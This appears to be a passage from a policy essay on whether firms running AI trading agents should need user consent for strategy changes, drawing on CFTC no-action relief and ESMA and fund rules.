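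Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives, already treat passive software differently from services that do more. Mondaq's *Regulation By Rulemaking* reports that in 2026 they extended relief first given to the crypto-wallet company Phantom. The staff will not recommend action against a company for failing to register as an introducing broker if it meets certain conditions and its software only passively enables users to trade derivatives. An agent that chooses the trades is hard to describe as passive. The relief concerns registration, not consent, but a similar test could separate a company that runs a strategy from one that only supplies a model or a connection.

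I think a company should have to ask only if it controls the strategy and can change it, whether through its staff or its software. That rule would cover a broker with its own agent but not Edsman, who would only be asking himself. A model vendor could have a smaller duty to announce new versions and keep old ones available for a while, so that whoever runs an agent can test it on the new version before switching. Both duties would cost money, and nobody has measured whether they would reduce users' losses.

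A consent duty would also need a narrower trigger than the testing rules. ESMA's definition of a material change covers anything that may alter an algorithm's behaviour. That is sensible for testing, because an extra test does not require the client's attention, but using it for consent would mean asking the client about nearly every revision an agent makes. The fund rules offer a better model, with a short list of decisions that belong to the client, such as borrowing, investing in new kinds of assets and raising the maximum loss. Someone would still have to write that list for each user in terms that code can check, and the loss limit would trigger consent only for users who had set one.
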